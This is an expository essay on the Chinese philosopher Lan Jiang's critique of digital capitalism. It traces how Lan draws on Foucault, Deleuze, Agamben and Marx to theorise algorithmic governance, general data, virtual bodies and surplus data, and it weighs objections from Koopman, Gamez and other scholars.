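# Lan Jiang on algorithmic governance, digital measurement and "cloud order"

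## Before 2017: Lan Jiang and three theories of power

Lan Jiang (蓝江) is a Chinese philosopher at Nanjing University who translates European radical thought and writes a Marxist critique of digital capitalism. Part of that critique concerns algorithmic governance, in which a state or company directs people's conduct through automated sorting, prediction and ranking of data. This depends on digital measurement, which turns bodies, behaviour and relations into data that someone can compare and act on. Lan calls the order that cloud platforms give to social life "cloud order" (云秩序). The ideas behind these terms come largely from Karl Marx and from three later thinkers, Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze and Giorgio Agamben, who disagreed about how power works and how it has changed.

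According to Nanjing University's *Faculty* page, Lan is a professor specializing in Western Marxism, especially contemporary French and continental radical left thought. The fullest account of Lan's career is *蓝江教授的国外马克思主义研究工作述评*, a survey of Lan's research by other scholars in the 2019 edition of a report on Marxism abroad, available on Fudan University's website. It gives totals of 19 translated books, two monographs and more than a hundred papers. These totals date from about spring 2020, since the survey also includes citation counts up to that April. The monograph total looks low, because the survey describes three books by Lan, on Agamben (2016), Alain Badiou (2018) and digital capitalism (2020).

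Nine of the translations are of Badiou, the French philosopher of the "event", and others are of Agamben and Jacques Rancière. Chinese internet users refer to these three and Slavoj Žižek as "ABRZ", according to The China Project's *The world according to Lu Xinghua, China's renegade philosopher*. In 2017, Lan turned from interpreting such thinkers to criticising digital capitalism, with a paper that introduced "general data" (一般数据), the pooled data of all users. Lan was still drawing on Agamben in 2020 to interpret the "new empire" of Donald Trump, according to the Fudan survey.

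### Discipline, biopolitics and security

People usually think of power as the capacity to make others do what they would not otherwise have done. In *Michel Foucault's perspective on biopolitics*, Lemm and Vatter (2017) explain that Foucault added that power also shapes who people become. On this view, power is a field of unequal relations that nobody owns, and it is closely tied to knowledge.

Discipline, in Foucault's sense, is power that trains individual bodies through surveillance, timetables, files and norms. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he introduces it with the example of a peasant being made into a soldier. Chignola (2018), in *The Mole & the Snake*, thinks readers forget this example because the book's opening execution scene is so vivid. The army gives the recruit a place in the ranks, breaks drill into separate movements, sets a time for each, and corrects whatever departs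 from the norm. Examinations then show how far each man has come and what function suits him. The recruit becomes both a particular person with a file and an interchangeable part of a unit.

Lan (2022) opens *What is Biopolitics* by defining biopolitics as politics in which power acts directly on biological life. Foucault meant above all the life of populations, and in his 1976 lectures he pointed to birth rates, death rates and the illnesses that steadily weaken a workforce. For example, a public hygiene campaign succeeds if fewer people in the city die the next year, and officials need not know whose lives it saved. Foucault contrasted this with the sovereign's older right to take life or let live. The Future of Indeterminacy's *Bio-politics* entry repeats his formula that modern power fosters life or disallows it "to the point of death". Lan also translated a paper by Daniel Defert, Foucault's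 partner, that gives the word a darker origin. In the Fudan survey's retelling of Defert's account, Foucault learned while lecturing in São Paulo in 1974 that doctors had helped Brazil's military government design torture, and he began to speak of biopolitics in the lectures that followed.

A security mechanism is a technique for governing a population through probabilities and tolerable ranges, without training each individual. Foucault developed the idea in his 1978 lectures, using smallpox as one of his cases. Towns had used discipline against plague, shutting people in their houses and inspecting them one by one. With smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century, officials and physicians instead asked how likely a person of a given age in a given place was to catch the disease, to die of it, or to die of the inoculation. They tried to bring the worst rates down towards the average,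 while the disease went on circulating within limits that the authorities could accept.

The security mechanism is the most important of Foucault's ideas for Lan's later work. In a paper on biopolitics from Foucault to the Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito, Lan took it as the starting point of the whole tradition. The Fudan survey connects it directly with what Lan would call digital biopolitics (数字—生命政治), the government of life through databases and algorithms. The connection is plausible, because a system that calculates risk for a whole population can act on people whom no institution has trained.

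### Moulds, modulation and the password

Deleuze thought that discipline was already in decline. His *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990) describes a general crisis of the places that had enclosed people: prison, hospital, factory, school and family. The essay grew out of his 1986 seminar on Foucault and takes Foucault's history as given. It adds the name "society of control" for a society that steers people continuously through codes and access, and no longer mainly by enclosing them.

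Deleuze's central contrast is between enclosures, which mould people, and control, which modulates them. An enclosure gives the person inside a fixed shape, and whoever leaves school for the barracks, or the barracks for the factory, starts again from zero. Control is like a mould that keeps changing shape while the material is still in it, so nobody is ever finished with anything. Deleuze's clearest example is pay. The factory held wages at a steady level for a whole body of workers, which helped the boss to watch them and the unions to organise them. The corporation adjusts each salary separately, through merit, contests and challenges, which turns workers into rivals. In education, perpetual training likewise replaces the school, and continuous assessment replaces the examination.

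Control also identifies people differently. A disciplinary institution identifies them by a signature, which picks out the individual, and a number, which gives their position in the mass. Control uses a code that works as a password, granting or refusing access to information. The individual becomes what Deleuze calls a "dividual", someone whom a system handles as separable pieces of data. His medical example is a medicine that singles out potential patients and people at risk without needing an actual patient or doctor. This looks much like Foucault's security mechanism, except that the calculation now applies to the individual case.

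Deleuze borrowed his best-known illustration from Félix Guattari, his frequent co-author. Guattari imagined a city in which residents use an electronic card to raise the barriers when they leave their apartment, street or neighbourhood. The card does not work on some days or between certain hours. The computer matters more than the barrier, because it tracks where everyone is and whether they are allowed to be there. No guard has to train the residents, and they move freely most of the time.

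Deleuze covers all this in only a few pages and calls his cases "very small examples". He gives no evidence of how widespread such systems were in 1990. The essay is better read as a programme for research, and much of Lan's later writing on platforms can be read as an attempt to carry it out.

### Bare life, the exception and the apparatus

Agamben came to biopolitics from law and theology. In *Homo Sacer* (1995) he took up a figure from archaic Roman law, a man whom anyone could kill without committing murder but whom no one could offer as a sacrifice. Such a man had lost the protection of both human and religious law. Agamben called this condition bare life, meaning life without political standing or protection from power.

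A state of exception is the legal means of producing bare life. A sovereign declares an emergency and suspends the ordinary law. The state can still detain or kill the people affected, but they lose the rules that limited how it could do so. Agamben's contemporary case in *State of Exception* (2003) was the United States order of November 2001 that allowed the indefinite detention of foreigners suspected of terrorism. He thought the camp, where the exception becomes permanent, showed more clearly than the prison what modern politics is capable of.

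The apparatus (*dispositif* in French) is Foucault's word for a network of techniques, rules and institutions that shapes what people can do and be. In *What Is an Apparatus?* (2006), Agamben extends it to nearly anything that can capture or steer the conduct of living beings, from prisons and factories to cigarettes and mobile phones. For him, a human subject emerges from the struggle between living beings and these apparatuses. This broad definition is useful to a critic of smartphones, but it does little to distinguish one device from another, so a theory of platforms has to draw those distinctions from elsewhere.

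Lan's own reading of Agamben began with language. According to the Fudan survey, Lan argued from a 2013 paper onwards that Agamben's philosophy of language is the foundation of all his other work, and that readers who know only the *Homo Sacer* books miss this. The key concept is the oath, which binds speakers to their words and which Agamben treats as the centre of a linguistic apparatus. In this interpretation, life becomes bare life when an oath is broken. Lan was therefore using the word "apparatus" well before writing about data, to explain how people become answerable for what they say.

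### Where the three disagree

Foucault treated biopolitics as something new. Lemke, in *The Government of Living Beings*, describes Foucault's concept as the diagnosis of a historical break, when life moved to the centre of political strategy. Agamben, in a sentence that Zhang and Fang (2022) quote in *马克思生命政治哲学思想及其价值意蕴*, placed biopolitics in the structure of human community from the very beginning. The dispute is about what biopolitics consists of. If its core is management, it needs statistics, clinics and administrators and began at a particular time, but if its core is the sovereign's power to cast someone out of the law, it needs none of these and is as old as politics. Agamben also made emergencies central, whereas Foucault, as Synapsis' *The Endemic Pandemic* (2020) points out, contrasted modern biopolitics with the long history of emergency government.

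Agamben's critics think he lost something by this. Garo (2020), in *Changing Life?*, speaks of a "metaphysical turn", and Córdoba, in *Genealogy, Life, Praxis*, accuses him of abusing Foucault's genealogy, a method for tracing how practices came to be what they are. Chignola objects more specifically that Foucault put resistance on the same level as power and insisted that life keeps escaping the techniques that manage it, and that talk of bare life leaves this out. The historical objection is serious for anyone explaining algorithms, because a structure that has always existed cannot account for what databases changed. Agamben's question of who has fallen outside the law's protection is still useful, though, because population averages do not show this.

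Deleuze and Foucault may disagree about whether one form of power replaces another. Deleuze wrote that control was replacing discipline, though he allowed that methods from the age of sovereigns might return in modified form. Chignola replies that Foucault never meant to mark off political epochs, that discipline and power over populations interact, and that Deleuze risks drawing too sharp a contrast between processes that remain entangled in practice. Commentators on Foucault also disagree about this. Žukauskaitė (2013), in *Nuo biopolitikos prie biofilosofijos*, summarises him as describing a sequence in which discipline replaces sovereign power and biopolitics replaces discipline, while PESA Agora's *Foucault, Biopolitics and the Critique of State Reason* presents biopolitics as a complement to the other two. The second reading fits better with what Foucault wrote in 1976 about disciplining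 the body and regulating the population, which Lemke (2014), in *Biopolitics and beyond*, describes as two dimensions of a single power over life.

Lan draws on both Foucault and Deleuze in the abstract of *What is Biopolitics*. Following Foucault, Lan describes discipline and population government as working together, with discipline normalising bodies at the micro level and population government operating at the macro level. But Lan also sets out four historical phases, the last of which is Deleuze's society of control, which governs through databases. The first phase, in which a division between politics and the household kept biological life out of public affairs, is close to the Greek distinction with which Agamben opens *Homo Sacer*.

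### Production and government

None of the three theories explains why anyone would want to govern life in these ways, or who profits. Lan went back to Marx to answer those questions. In a paper on production and government, which the Fudan survey doesn't date but discusses before the digital work, Lan argued that Marx's critique of political economy and Foucault's critique of biopolitics are two sides of one critique of capitalism. The paper's model is parallax, the apparent shift of an object when the observer moves. Lan took the term from Žižek, who uses it for pairs of views that no third standpoint can merge. Capitalism is a system that extracts surplus value from labour when viewed from production, and one that makes bodies usable and populations manageable when viewed from government.

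Lan held that neither view is enough alone. According to the Fudan survey, Lan argued that communism requires a critique of biopolitics as well as of political economy, because it presupposes something held in common, while modern political philosophy starts from the separate individual. The survey also reports Lan's view that a purely biopolitical critique never reaches the point where criticism would really hurt capitalism. These are other scholars' paraphrases, but they agree with Lan's own later summary. In *Reconceptualizing and Critiquing Platform Capitalism*, Lan (2024) says that a critique of platforms must return to both Marx and Foucault.

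Foucault's own writing gives good support for the pairing. He once wondered what difference there could be between being a historian and being a Marxist, a remark quoted at the head of an essay in Viewpoint Magazine. More directly, he wrote in 1976 that capitalism needed the controlled insertion of bodies into production and the adjustment of population to economic processes. Chignola builds on this passage, arguing that the accumulation of people had to be made compatible with the accumulation of capital. But if that is right, Foucault's account already connects production and government, and the idea of parallax may overstate the distance between them.

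Other Chinese Marxists have closed the gap altogether. Wang (2020), in *工厂的生命政治学分析*, argues from *Capital* that the typical site of biopolitics is the factory, and that Foucault's prison and Agamben's camp are untypical. In Wang's account, the assembly line, scientific management and factory law already form an apparatus, so Marx needs no supplement. Lan has since moved some way in this direction. Wang and Lan (2024), in *Historical examination of the governance logic of capitalism*, treat political economy as a theory of how to govern, and economic doctrines as techniques of rule. Mercantilists, who saw wealth only in gold and silver, wanted the state to direct economic life, while thinkers from the physiocrats to Adam Smith developed a "naturalism" of government that left production and exchange free.

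Polleri (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Marx-Foucault*, still asks whether critical thought can combine Marx and Foucault at all. In practice, Lan's early formula does not settle which should take precedence when they conflict. For example, a company might govern its users in ways that bring it no profit, or a state might collect data for reasons that have little to do with capital. A critic using parallax can describe such a case in both Marx's and Foucault's terms, but parallax provides no way to decide which description explains it.

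## 2017 to early 2022: from population statistics to the measured life

For Lan, data was a case where production and government use the same material. A platform can use its records of users both to make a profit and to steer them. Lan's first paper on the subject, "Digital Alienation and General Data: Overture to a Critique of Digital Capitalism", appeared in 2017. According to the Fudan survey, Lan argued in it that population statistics, the most important instrument of biopolitical government, were the seed of digital capitalism.

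Governments turn births and deaths into figures, compare them across towns and years, and act on the differences. Digital platforms do much the same with clicks, purchases and journeys, but they measure continuously and for profit.

Lan has also suggested a much older origin. In *Data, Labor, and Platform Capital*, which circulates in an unofficial English translation, Chen and Lan begin with the sixteenth-century "cat organ", an example they take from the American critic Michael Betancourt. The instrument held cats in a row with their tails under a keyboard, and each key yanked one tail. The image of living creatures reduced to separate notes is memorable, but the cat organ didn't record or compare anything, so population statistics are a better precursor to the platform.

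### General data

Lan modelled general data on two of Marx's terms. "Labour in general" is work considered apart from any particular trade, and the "general intellect", from Marx's manuscripts of 1857–58, is the knowledge that a society has accumulated and built into its machines. General data likewise comes from everyone. According to the survey, it forms and evolves inside cloud computing until it exists independently of anyone's consciousness. For example, one person's record of late-night taxi rides is worth little alone, but pooled with millions of others it helps a company predict demand and set prices. The pool barely changes if that person closes the account.

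Lan uses "digital capital" to mean capital that profits by seizing this pool, and ranks it as the third dominant form of capital, after industrial and financial capital. In a paper on social existence in the digital age, Lan described digital capital as a network made from the traces everyone leaves online. Once formed, this network has power over each participant and can act directly on the two older forms of capital. For instance, a delivery company that knows what a district orders can dictate terms to the restaurants there.

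Other Marxists dispute the term "digital capital". Yu (2021), in *“数字劳动”与“数字资本”的政治经济学分析*, argues that it violates Marx's own usage. In Yu's account, a company's platform is constant capital, the part of capital spent on equipment and materials. The software that gathers and processes data is an instrument of labour, and the data is only what the labour works on, like ore in a smelter. Yu thinks comparing the digital world to land would fit Marx better than comparing it to capital. The choice affects how platform profits are explained, because a landowner collects rent while an industrial capitalist extracts surplus value from workers. Lan later returned to how data becomes capital in *A Critique of Digital Labor from the Perspective of Historical Materialism*, and based the critique on the new relation between capital and labour. Yu's objection matters less for Lan's claims about government,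 since a company can use data to rank and steer people however Marxists classify that data.

The "alienation" in the 2017 title is the young Marx's word for the condition of workers whose own product confronts them as an alien power. According to the Fudan survey, Lan distinguishes two ways of criticising its digital form: the young Marx's, which criticises relations of production, and György Lukács's, which criticises the productive forces themselves. Lan sides with Marx. On this view, the harm comes from the separation between the data and the people who produce them, not from measurement itself, so Lan's remedy is sharing.

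### The virtual body and the monster

In two 2018 papers, Lan turned from the pool of data to the individual user. To buy, talk or work on a platform, a person needs an identity built from data, such as an account with a history, contacts and ratings. Lan calls this identity the virtual body (虚体). Marx had described how relations between things come to dominate relations between people. Lan thinks virtual bodies now dominate those human relations and hollow out the flesh-and-blood person's self. For example, a platform treats a driver with a low rating according to that rating, even if he drives perfectly well.

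This is hard to reconcile with the theory of alienation from the year before. Shared ownership could end the problem if the problem is who owns the data, but it may make little difference if the virtual body empties the person, because a driver who co-owned the platform would still have a rating.

The second 2018 paper combines the virtual body with Agamben's *homo sacer* and with the Umwelt, the world as a particular organism perceives it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who developed the idea of the Umwelt, gave the example of the tick, whose world contains little beyond the smell, warmth and skin of mammals. Agamben discusses Uexküll in *The Open*, which Lan translated. Lan argues that the digital environment takes away people's own Umwelt and replaces it with one made of links between virtual bodies. A person who loses their world this way becomes a "monster", who lives in the cracks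 of the new one. The monster is an outcast like *homo sacer*, but is also frightening. Lan sees the monster as the only workable way beyond digital capitalism, because it might break up the smooth surface of the interface.

The survey's summary gives no example of a monster. People without a smartphone or an account seem to qualify, but they usually have less power than users. Lan gives the excluded some capacity to resist, which Chignola found missing from discussions of bare life. But the argument still needs a reason why exclusion would make anyone dangerous to a platform.

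### Algorithms as a security mechanism

Lan started from Foucault instead in "Digital Biopolitics in the Intelligent Age", which the survey presents as the counterpart to the paper on monsters. Lan argues that the security mechanism, which does not need disciplined individuals, had not fully developed in Foucault's lifetime and that digital technology has now given it a new form, digital biopolitics. Unlike the officials who studied smallpox, an algorithm can recalculate a risk whenever a new record arrives, and for much smaller groups. Lan concludes that people must look for hope within a life that numbers and algorithms already control, whereas the monster in the other paper roamed outside the borders of that life.

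An observation by the philosopher Patrick Gamez supports the choice of security over discipline. The panopticon is a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Gamez (2023) points out in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self* that it works because people who could be seen at any moment restrain themselves. Online, however, people often disclose intimate and sometimes transgressive details with surprisingly little concern. Gamez admits this evidence is anecdotal. But if it is right, collecting data does not discipline most users, and a mechanism that needs only users' records describes platforms better.

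### Four phases of biopolitics

Lan put these ideas into a longer history in *What is Biopolitics*, which the Wuhan University journal published in January 2022. Lan's abstract describes four phases:

1. **The household.** Politics and the family are separate, and this keeps biological life out of politics.
2. **Phrenology.** In the modern era, the theory that the shape of a skull reveals a person's mental faculties becomes a mark for telling "civilised and free" societies from "barbaric" natural ones. Biology now decides what counts as political.
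3. **The prison file.** Foucault's history of nineteenth-century prisons shows a disciplinary society in which the record of a life becomes a tool of government. Capitalism normalises individual bodies and also governs the population.
4. **The database.** Big data and algorithms turn everyone's biological life into data. The result is a society of control that governs through databases, which Lan calls the digital biopolitics of the intelligent age.

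The role of biology changes at each step. Biology is first outside politics, then marks the boundary of politics, then becomes something for officials to record and correct, and finally becomes a continuous source of data. The last step creates a problem for the 2018 paper. If databases hold everyone's life, no monster can live outside them, so exclusion would have to happen inside the database, through a low score or a blocked account.

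The table below is an illustration and does not come from Lan. It shows how a phrenologist, a prison and a platform might each treat the same imaginary labourer, born in a colonised country.

| | Measured skull | Prison file | Platform profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | A phrenologist with callipers | Warders, a doctor and a chaplain | A phone's sensors and a company's software |
| What they record | The size and shape of the head, once | Offence, conduct, work and health, over the whole sentence | Location, working hours, purchases and ratings, continuously |
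| What they compare it with | A chart of faculties, and skulls from peoples already ranked as civilised or savage | The prison's norm of good conduct, and the labourer's own earlier record | The records of millions of other users |
| What happens next | Officials cite the result as a reason to deny the labourer's people political rights | Staff reward, punish or retrain the labourer, and advise on release | Software offers or withholds jobs and credit, or suspends the account |

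The phrenologist's ranking exists before the measurement, which only gives officials a scientific reason for it. The prison staff want to change the labourer, so they need to know whether last year's treatment worked. The platform needs a prediction good enough to act on, and it doesn't have to change the labourer or assess the labourer's character to get one. Its standard of comparison shifts whenever other users change their behaviour.

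### Do the phases form one line?

The chronological order of the phases does not show that one led to the next. In 2017 Lan traced digital capitalism to population statistics, but the 2022 abstract puts phrenology and the prison file before the database and includes population government only as one half of the third phase. A statistician counts people whose names do not matter, a prison officer keeps a file on one named prisoner, and a phrenologist claims to read an inborn nature. A modern database can serve all three purposes, which may be why each practice looks like the database's origin.

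Other Chinese Marxists divide the history differently. In *资本主义治理术的逻辑运演及其批判*, Ma and Zhang (2022) sort it by where capital governs. Industrial capital trained docile bodies inside the factory, finance capital reshaped everyday life outside it, and digital capital now works on platforms, where it targets minds more than bodies. In Wang's analysis of the factory, scientific management aims to produce useful and docile subjects, which is probably closer to what a delivery app does to its riders than a prison file is. But a history that begins in the factory barely covers racial ranking, which is central to Lan's second phase.

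Lan's phases need evidence that people carried classifications from one system into the next, connecting the skull to the database. The American philosopher Colin Koopman has done something like this for race in *How We Became Our Data* (2019). By Gamez's summary, the book describes how the American property business collected racial data between the world wars, as selling houses became a profession. Visible differences between people became entries in a data system, which affected who could get credit. This made possible "redlining", refusing loans to whole districts because of who lived there.

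### Security or control?

Lan uses "digital biopolitics" for two different mechanisms. In the paper on the intelligent age, it means an updated form of Foucault's security mechanism, which deals with rates across a population. In the 2022 abstract, it means Deleuze's society of control, which deals with what a particular person may reach.

Control and security can each occur without the other. Gamez repeats an example from Jathan Sadowski, a critic of digital capitalism, of cars that stop working in traffic because the owner is late with a payment. This is control in Deleuze's sense, and it does not require probabilities, since the software checks for a payment and blocks the car. A health agency practises security when it uses pooled phone records to see whether a city is travelling less during an epidemic, and it can do this without blocking anyone.

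But they often work together. A lender calculates risk from the records of a whole population, then uses the result to refuse one applicant. General data makes this possible because the same pool of data is used to describe everyone and to make predictions about each person. In *Digital Scorched Earth and Surplus Data*, Lan later found a similar mixture in the work of Byung-Chul Han, Jonathan Crary and Nancy Fraser, three critics of contemporary capitalism. In Lan's summary, they depict platforms that keep every user on a set path while treating users as indistinguishable units of traffic.

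So Lan can defend the merger for scoring systems, but not for every use of data. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If an error in a city's travel figures leads to a bad policy, officials can correct it with better figures, but an applicant whom a lender has wrongly refused needs someone to appeal to.

### Is data power biopolitics at all?

Koopman doubts that biopolitics is the right name for the power of data. Koopman (2014), in *Michel Foucault's Critical Empiricism Today*, already discussed "infopower" alongside biopower and asked whether readers should be more selective about which parts of Foucault they use. The 2019 book argues the point through three American histories, which match the stages of data processing. Standardised birth registration, which attaches a newborn to a record, is the input. Psychologists' personality traits are the processing, and racial data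 in property is the output.

Koopman calls what the three have in common "fastening". The word has two senses here, since data ties people tightly to an identity and also speeds their passage through institutions. Gamez's distinction between data and information, though drawn for another purpose, helps illustrate this. "8 years old" is data, while "Sabrina is 8 years old" is information. A birth certificate ties the age to Sabrina, so a school can admit her without asking anyone who knows her.

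On this account, data had power over people well before digital platforms existed. Koopman insists that critics study the formats in which institutions collect data, as well as the algorithms that process it. Lan's idea of general data needs this addition, because someone has to decide which boxes a form contains before anyone can pool the answers. Koopman also rejects dividing history into epochs. He sees infopower as a layer added to biopower, as biopower was added to discipline, and holds that the older forms still operate.

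Gamez agrees about the layers but thinks infopower is a set of new techniques, not a new form of power. Gamez argues that a form of power, in Foucault's sense, involves its own way of knowing and its own kind of self. Email, for example, changed people's relations to authority without requiring a theory of "mailpower". Koopman treats the social media profile as the emblem of the informational self because it forces people into categories that a company has prepared. Gamez replies that all social life offers people ready-made categories. For Gamez, digital capitalism intensifies biopolitics and is continuous with what Foucault described.

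Gamez rightly warns against inventing a new form of power for every new device. But the same article argues that big data has changed both what counts as knowledge and what kind of selves people are. By Gamez's own test, digital power therefore looks new, unless a new form of power requires more than these two changes.

The problem is clearer under Lan's own definition of biopolitics as power that acts *directly* on biological life. By that definition, a heart monitor that reports to an insurer probably qualifies, but a credit record does not. Lan could reply that fastening is a technique of digital biopolitics. The virtual body would be the identity to which a system fastens someone, and general data would be the pool that collects the records. On this account, a refusal of credit affects where people live, how long they work and whether they can afford a doctor. Lan could add that Koopman's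 histories don't settle who owns the pool and who profits from enlarging it. Gamez would dispute part of this, agreeing with Foucault that a new economic system does not automatically produce a new kind of self.

Given this reply, Lan would have to drop "directly" from the definition and treat the four phases as layers. The reply would also cast doubt on the claim that virtual bodies hollow people out. Koopman denies that the data self is a mere double of the real one, and some Chinese Marxists have taken up this idea. Liu (2022), in *历史唯物主义视阈中数字资本的异化及其扬弃*, quotes Koopman's remark that datafied identities tattoo us, and hopes for a "new subject" that people and technology would form by shaping each other. If data is already part of who people are, there is no complete person apart from the virtual body for it to hollow out. Lan could still make the more modest claim that when a person and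 their profile conflict, the platform acts on the profile.

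## 2022 to 2023: cloud order and the rules beneath the interface

A platform that acts on people's profiles needs rules for what each profile may do. Lan does not define "cloud order" in any of the works discussed here, or explain how it differs from law, custom or the market, so the rest of this section covers Lan's related account of platforms instead.

In early 2020, Lan still treated online order largely as a moral matter. *新时代网络空间道德建设刍议* (Lan, 2020) responded to a Chinese state plan for citizens' morality, issued in October 2019, which included a chapter on cyberspace. Lan wanted the internet to spread correct opinion, and wanted users to recognise false or harmful information and learn to discipline themselves. Moral educators could use data collection and algorithms to draw a digital portrait of each person's thinking and fit their teaching to it. This is close to Foucault's account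 of discipline, in which every pupil has a file and is corrected towards a norm. Lan presented it as an opportunity, despite having condemned the power of identities built from data two years earlier in the paper on monsters.

Three years later, Lan was looking for order in software instead of morals. "Digital Scorched Earth and Surplus Data" appeared in the first 2023 issue of the Chinese journal *Qiusuo*, and this report uses an unofficial English translation. Lan argues that technical systems have uprooted people, that the protocols beneath the interface determine in advance what can appear on it, and that hope lies in data the platforms have left unused.

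### People without roots

Lan begins with Martin Heidegger's description, in his Freiburg lectures of winter 1929–30, of waiting four hours for a train at a small station. Heidegger has a book but cannot read it, so he studies the timetable, counts the trees along the road and keeps looking at his watch. In Lan's reading, Heidegger had often passed through this town without noticing it, because it was only a point on his route, and the wait let him see it for the first time.

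Heidegger's lectures don't quite support this. He used the station to illustrate the shallowest of three forms of boredom, in which a place has nothing to offer the person stuck there. Lan applies to the station what Heidegger wrote about the deepest form, which opens up a person's possibilities. But the point about routes doesn't depend on Heidegger, since a commuter can pass through a town for years and know only its station platform.

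Lan then turns to *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing", a word Heidegger used in a 1953 lecture for the way modern technology leads people to treat everything, including themselves, as stock to be ordered and used. Lan gives this an economic cause, drawing on the French Marxist Henri Lefebvre, who thought the bourgeoisie controlled markets partly by manipulating abstract space. In this account, capitalism depends on workers as units of labour power that move between home and workplace, and anything they might notice on the way is irrelevant to it.

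The word "uprooted" comes from the French philosopher Simone Weil. She thought wage earners suffered most from uprootedness, especially those on piece rates, who had to keep their minds on small sums. Piece rates are the most useful example in this part of the essay because they show how a pay rule can direct someone's attention without a guard or a timetable, and an app that pays per delivery works the same way.

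By this account, however, uprooting began long before digital technology. Lan answers that industrial workers could still resist with their bodies, as in the Paris Commune of 1871, whereas digital networks also take hold of what Lan calls workers' souls. This claim is too strong, since delivery riders in several countries have gone on strike, often using their phones to organise.

Lan does not propose a return to the land or the small town. Lan had already rejected a related remedy from the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who thinks people can overcome the alienation of an accelerating society through "resonance" with the world. According to the Fudan survey, Lan thought Rosa's critique did not go far enough.

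### What can appear on the interface

The second step relies on two books by Jonathan Crary. In *24/7*, Crary discussed drugs that would let soldiers and workers manage with less sleep. Lan builds a short history around this, in which workers in Marx's time were their own masters once they left the factory. In the consumer society that Jean Baudrillard described, advertising reached their leisure but not their dreams. Now capital extends to all 24 hours of the day. The claim about Marx's time is doubtful, because many nineteenth-century workers lived in company housing and bought their food at company shops.

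The title comes from Crary's *Scorched Earth* (2022). Crary traces "scorch" to an Old French word for flaying, and defines scorched earth as a place once full of life that can no longer recover. Lan moves the image from the planet to the internet, arguing that the living earth still exists but people staring at screens no longer see it. Lan mentions pollution and global warming but calls the digital abstraction of life the more fundamental cause of scorched earth. That is hard to accept literally, since greenhouse gases warm the planet regardless of screen use. Lan doesn't take up Crary's conclusion that any liveable future will be offline.

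Lan takes from Žižek the idea that nobody on a digital interface ever meets another person face to face. One screen persona may hide several people, one person may run several personas, or a persona may have no person behind it. The user deals instead with what the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan called the big Other, the anonymous order of rules and meanings that people rely on when they communicate. Lan locates this order in the software, where the most basic protocols have already determined what is compatible with the interface, and nothing else appears on it. *Critique of Digital Capitalism and the Reconstruction of Proletarian Collectivity* extends the idea of the interface to the whole world, which technology seems to have turned into "a highly datafied and intelligent interface".

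Lan doesn't compare protocols with law, custom or the market in the *Qiusuo* essay, but an example shows where the differences might lie. If a city bans street trading, a trader can still set up a stall, then argue with the inspector or appeal against the fine. If the neighbours only disapprove, the trader can put up with it. But a shopping platform can leave a seller's account without any means of listing goods. The seller has broken no rule, so there is no penalty to contest, and unlike Guattari's resident with the electronic card, the seller sees no barrier. Market pressure may explain why the company designed the account that way, and Lan does think that finance and profit set the rules of the digital world, but the seller faces a missing button rather than a price to negotiate.

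Lan exaggerates how complete this control is. He describes an interface with no "trash" or remainders, smoother even than the Paris shopping arcades that the German critic Walter Benjamin studied. Yet companies employ moderators because unwanted material keeps appearing, and users get banned words past filters with puns, misspellings and screenshots. Lan's description fits the design of a form or an account well, because it limits what a user can enter at all. It fits a ranking algorithm less well, because the algorithm only makes a post hard to find, and the post's author can still send friends a link.

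In *Appropriation, Recognition and Panarchy*, another article from the same year, Lan (2023) gives the algorithm a place in Hegel's theory of self-consciousness. For Hegel, a self first meets an Other in objects, which it negates by using them. It then meets another self, and their life-and-death struggle leaves one as master and the other as slave. Lan adds a third Other, which is more than a material object and communicates with people through algorithms and big data. A recommendation feed might be an example, since it responds to its user but cannot fight or submit. Lan thinks self-consciousness can hold its own against the third Other only through "panarchy" (扰沌), but calls this an indeterminate, metaphorical concept, and it gives a user of the feed little idea of what to do.

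### Surplus data

A critic has to look beneath the interface if nothing out of place appears on it. Lan's model is Benjamin, who in his last writings on history attacked the telling of the past as one smooth sequence. Benjamin's example was Robespierre, who saw ancient Rome as a past charged with the present. Lan argues that the smooth sequence suits the ruling class, and he sees the moments that don't fit it as openings for revolution.

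Lan connects these moments with F. W. J. Schelling's "indivisible remainder", the part of reality that no system can absorb. Žižek compares it to a piece of rubbish that stops a machine from running smoothly. In Lan's account, Benjamin looked for such rubbish in the alleys of Paris, among the things that did not belong in the arcades.

Lan takes the method from Foucault, whose "archaeology" studies the rules that make certain statements possible in a given period, without assuming that each period grew smoothly out of the one before. Lan recalls that Foucault used obscure records from the Bastille prison to recover another possible history. For a newly found document to matter, someone also has to invent a way of speaking that gives it significance. Foucault mentions the discovery of fossil series. Strange bones had always turned up in quarries, but they became evidence of extinct species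 only after naturalists had the concept of extinction.

The digital equivalent comes from the French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler, who argued that everything people do online leaves a trace that a machine can store and process. Even an accidental click produces data. Lan's argument then runs as follows:

1. Platforms collect traces of all kinds, whether or not the user meant to leave them.
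2. They write algorithms to extract only what serves the platform.
3. The algorithms therefore use a tiny fraction of the data, and the rest sits on servers like papers that nobody has opened for a century.
4. This surplus data still exists, so a new kind of algorithm could bring it to light and break the apparent unity of the interface.

Lan describes surplus data in two inconsistent ways, first as data that capitalist algorithms *cannot* digest, like the rubbish in the machine, and then as data that they merely *do not* use. A cancelled taxi booking or a photograph that nobody opened again might count as surplus data, but an unused taxi record doesn't obstruct the algorithms. It is probably in the same format as the records the company does use, and the company may need only one query to retrieve it.

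The comparison with archives has a further weakness. Foucault could read the Bastille's papers because the Revolution had removed them from the fortress and they had ended up in a public library. The revolution came before the archaeology, whereas Lan hopes that archaeology will make change possible. The prisoners in those files were also long dead, while a platform's unused data includes the private messages of living people who may not want them exposed.

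### Exchange without a subject

Lan does not expect users to find surplus data by looking harder, because the interface has already shaped what they look for. Lan thinks a change of viewpoint would not help either, even Žižek's parallax. This differs from the earlier paper on production and government, in which, according to the Fudan survey, Lan thought the first signs of a future society were visible only in the gap between Marx's critique and Foucault's.

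Lan proposes inter-objectivity (物体间性) rather than a new viewpoint. The term means direct exchange between objects, or between data, without a human subject in between. New algorithms of inter-objectivity would intercept the algorithms that capital controls and let surplus data appear in new ways. Lan pictures capital as Charon, the ferryman of the dead, who controls the crossing between the virtual and the real and dissolves once the new algorithms take over. Lan (2024) returned to the idea in *Inter-objectivity and the Birth of New Materialism*, arguing that the metaverse, a shared virtual world, forces philosophers to rethink basic concepts, including that of an object.

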